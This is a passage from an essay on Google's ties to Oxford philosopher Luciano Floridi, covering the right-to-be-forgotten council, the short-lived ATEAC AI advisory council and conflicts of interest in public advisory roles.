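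The study closest to the OII's kind of work is about social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for ties between their authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted funding, employment and joint work with company staff, but only within the three to five years covered by the journals' disclosure rules. They found ties in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have found one in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Under similar rules, Google's 2015 support for Floridi would still have counted as a tie when he declared no conflict in 2017.

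Bak-Coleman and colleagues could compare public records with CVs for some of the journals' academic editors. Published acknowledgements and lists of awards revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If that is typical, a search of acknowledgements will miss most company funding, including at Oxford.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that ties to industry were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred studies that put the responsibility on users. But the team acknowledged that the companies may have drawn researchers towards one subject or may have funded people who were already studying it.

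Bosten and Kleinberg proposed separating these explanations by comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company. The same comparison would work for grants. At the OII, it would involve only a few people and would have to start with the date of Google's auditing grant, which is still unclear.

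## Floridi's seat on Google's 2019 AI council

Floridi also advised Google directly on a European privacy ruling in 2014 and 2015. In 2019 he joined the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), an AI advisory body that Google cancelled nine days after announcing it.

### The "right to be forgotten" council

In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove links to personal information that was inadequate or no longer relevant. The case concerned Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. Searches for his name still brought up 1998 notices about the repossession of his home. The court left Google to judge each request. Floridi wrote in the Huffington Post that by February 2015 the company had received about 210,000 requests and granted about 40% of them.

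Google set up a council to advise it on how to decide right-to-be-forgotten requests. Floridi said he looked forward to joining a board of "external and independent experts" in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google’s Advisory Council* (2014), but two of the ten members were Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its chief legal officer, David Drummond. The council held seven consultations around Europe in autumn 2014. Critics complained that Google had picked both the members and the speakers, according to Santa Clara University's *Revisiting the Right to Be Forgotten*.

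Floridi based his approach on his philosophical view that a person's information is part of the person, much as an arm is. In Pacific Standard's *Google’s Philosopher*, he said that he could sell his hair but not his liver, and that Google should draw a similar line by asking whether the information in a request was "constitutive of that person". The council's report of 5 February 2015 used more conventional criteria: the person's role in public life, the type of information, its source and its age. The council also recommended that Google remove links from all its European sites, but not worldwide, and notify publishers where the law allowed.

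Floridi disagreed with the report on two points but did not add a dissent. He wanted links removed only from the search site of the person's own country, and he wanted publishers to have a right of appeal. He urged the other members not to add dissents either, but five of the eight outside members did, according to Härting (2015), *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on „Right to be Forgotten“*. One of them, the Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, opposed making a company the judge of free expression and privacy at all.

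He preferred national removal, which would have required less of Google than it was already doing. He defended this position by citing the figure that over 95% of European searches took place on local versions of Google. Google had regularly made the same point at the hearings, telling the council that only 5% of EU users switched to google.com. A critic on an LSE blog noted that this number covered all searches, not just searches for a person's name. Someone looking up a job applicant or a new neighbour may well be more likely to switch to google.com than someone looking for a recipe.

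Floridi was less convenient for Google in other respects. He and Julia Powles, a Cambridge researcher who later co-wrote a reply to his right-to-explanation paper, had recommended examining how Google actually handled requests. The council's report did not include such an examination, according to The Conversation's *Google's lip service to privacy*.

The Drum (2015), citing the council's own report, wrote that the members received only their expenses and had no contract or non-disclosure agreement with Google. Floridi was the only philosopher among them, which explains Pacific Standard's headline. The related label "in-house philosopher" suits him less well, since he did not work for Google. Google once had an official in-house philosopher, Damon Horowitz, the subject of First Things' *Google's In-House Philosopher*.

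### What Google wanted from ATEAC

The 2019 council, ATEAC, grew partly out of Google employees' protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI. In 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. The council was to advise on hard cases under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members. Besides Floridi they were:

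- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist of privacy at Carnegie Mellon
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
- De Kai, a computer scientist in Hong Kong

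The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Members would speak for themselves, not their institutions. Google did not promise to follow their advice or to explain itself if it ignored them.

Google's announcement did not mention pay. In the Vox article *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, Piper (2019) called a place on the council "an unpaid, toothless position", which matches Floridi's own description.

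In its biographies of the members, Google (2019) introduced Floridi as director of the Digital Ethics Lab. It did not mention that it had donated money for a doctoral student in that lab, or that he had served on the earlier council. Bryson's biography, by contrast, did mention her consulting work for companies. Exeter College, Floridi's Oxford college, also left out the funding in its notice, *Professor Floridi appointed to Google’s Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019).

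### The collapse

Google announced the council on 26 March 2019. Floridi said on Twitter that he was excited to join. On 30 March, Acquisti tweeted that he would not take up his place because he didn't believe it was "the right forum" for his work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He declined to say more when a reporter asked.

On Monday 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. They cited her opposition to legal protections for gay and transgender people and her views on immigration, and accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of the people affected (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President … Off A.I. Council*). By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019).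 Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed.

Gibbens drew a smaller protest. Some AI researchers called on Google to remove her because she had worked on American military drones, and her appointment reopened the argument over Maven. MIT Technology Review guessed from the timing that Google might have chosen her and James to appease critics on the right, since its chief executive was meeting President Trump at about the same time.

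On 3 April, Floridi wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice was "a grave error" and that Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views" (quoted in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, 2019). He hoped she would resign and had personally recommended that Google remove her.

Floridi also explained what he would do if she stayed, which many reports of the "grave error" remark left out. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) has the fullest account. He had not known in advance who the other members would be. He still thought the council was a good idea, and since Google had asked for his advice as well as hers, he would double his efforts and argue for tolerance from inside. If he failed to make any difference, he wrote, "resigning may be the only solution in the future," but he was not convinced he should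 resign before trying.

Google told Vox on Thursday 4 April that the council, which had not yet met, "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending it.

### What was lost

Bryson's *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* gives the most detailed account of what the council would have done. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted the members to "stress test" it at their first meeting, which was a few weeks away. They were to spend a whole day on it, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them all year. Bryson had planned to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as from their posture, laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet.

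Bryson had asked people at Google how they picked the members. They said they wanted people from varied backgrounds who knew things Google didn't and would speak bluntly, but who could also listen and change their minds. By that account, Google chose James deliberately. Bryson stressed that ATEAC was not an ethics board and that Google never meant it to have executive control. She concluded that everyone would be less safe without the meeting, including the groups whose interests the protesters had defended.

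She bases this on what Google's staff told her, and nobody can say whether the company would have changed the policy. Several of the experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* doubted that such a body could have achieved much. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought that four meetings a year were too few to alter the course of product development. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted a board with authority to refuse projects. Schuett's later paper, *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, put more weight on the resistance to disputed members. The row over James explains why the council fell apart within nine days, but the council's lack of power is a reason to doubt that it would have mattered if it had lasted.

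### Where Oxford's funding came in

Google's payments to Oxford seem to have played no part in the council's collapse. The staff petition asked for James's removal because of her views. Vox, The Register and Kowitt did not mention the payments in their reports. MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong, and none of them mentioned the payments either. Several complained about how Google had selected the members, including Patrick Lin, who objected that it had appointed only one philosopher.

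Williams wrote about Floridi's seat and the OII's Google funding together on 6 June 2019, two months after the council was cancelled, and appears to have been the first to do so. He mentioned the seat in one sentence, after listing Floridi's public appointments, and did not suggest that the funding had led to it. Google had known Floridi since 2014, before any of its known payments for his research, so it did not need to fund his work to know of him.

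The more serious concern is that Floridi's work for public bodies overlapped with his ties to Google for several years. In January 2016 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, announced that he would join its six-member ethics group, as he discussed in *Digital Ethics, Facebook, and Bentham's Panopticon* (Blog of the APA, 2016). His later appointments concerned AI more directly.

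| Year | Tie to Google | Public role |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Right-to-be-forgotten council; support for the project on online service providers | |
| 2016 | | Ethics group of the European Data Protection Supervisor |
| 2018 | Donation for a doctorate in his lab, from October | European Commission's expert group on AI; board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| 2019 | ATEAC | Commission expert group; Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; adviser to the Information Commissioner's Office |

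When Williams wrote his article, Floridi was an adviser to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain and was investigating claims that Google had broken EU data law. Williams did not say that Floridi had any part in the investigation. But the case shows why combining company funding, a seat on the company's council and advisory work for a regulator matters even if the adviser is scrupulous. A regulator consults an academic because it wants a view from someone with nothing at stake. If a company pays for work in his lab, he has something to lose by offending it, and if he also sits on its council, he hears its side at length and in private. He may give the same advice he would have given anyway, but the regulator can't check, and if it doesn't know about the funding, it won't think to seek a second opinion.

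The Commission's expert group is an example of how this can distort a committee's apparent balance. Williams reported that around half of its 52 members represented industry. One of the others, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, spent six months helping to draft "red lines", including bans on autonomous lethal weapons and social credit scoring. Industry representatives and some other members then insisted on removing the phrase, and the final text called these matters "critical concerns". Williams did not report which side Floridi took. But anyone counting members by employer would have put Floridi among the academics, who were supposed to offset industry.

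Outside experts still have good reasons to take such seats. Companies write policies on technologies like face recognition long before legislators do, and Bryson argued that they cannot simply wait for the law. If outsiders refuse to look at those policies, only employees will. An adviser who has watched a company make decisions may also be more useful to a regulator, if he can talk about what he saw. The 2014 council had no non-disclosure agreements, and Google encouraged ATEAC's members to share general lessons from their work.

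Floridi publicly told Google in April 2019 that it had made a grave ethical mistake, which is some evidence that his seat did not keep him silent. But the criticism was fairly easy to make, because thousands of Google's own employees were already making it and it concerned an appointment, not a product or a source of revenue. ATEAC ended before he had to take a position on anything that Google sold.

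An unpaid seat is also easier to defend without a grant, because the company then has little to take away. Floridi could have kept both the seat and the grant and still reduced the conflict by declaring the funding to each public body he advised and recusing himself from its dealings with Google. Those bodies published so little about their advisers' interests that it is unknown whether he did either.

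Magnus Rattray, director of the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, said in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* that it would be "much better if big tech pays tax" and governments, rather than the companies, then funded the research centres. Rattray was involved with the Alan Turing Institute, where Floridi chaired the data ethics group, and himself faced questions about its corporate funding.
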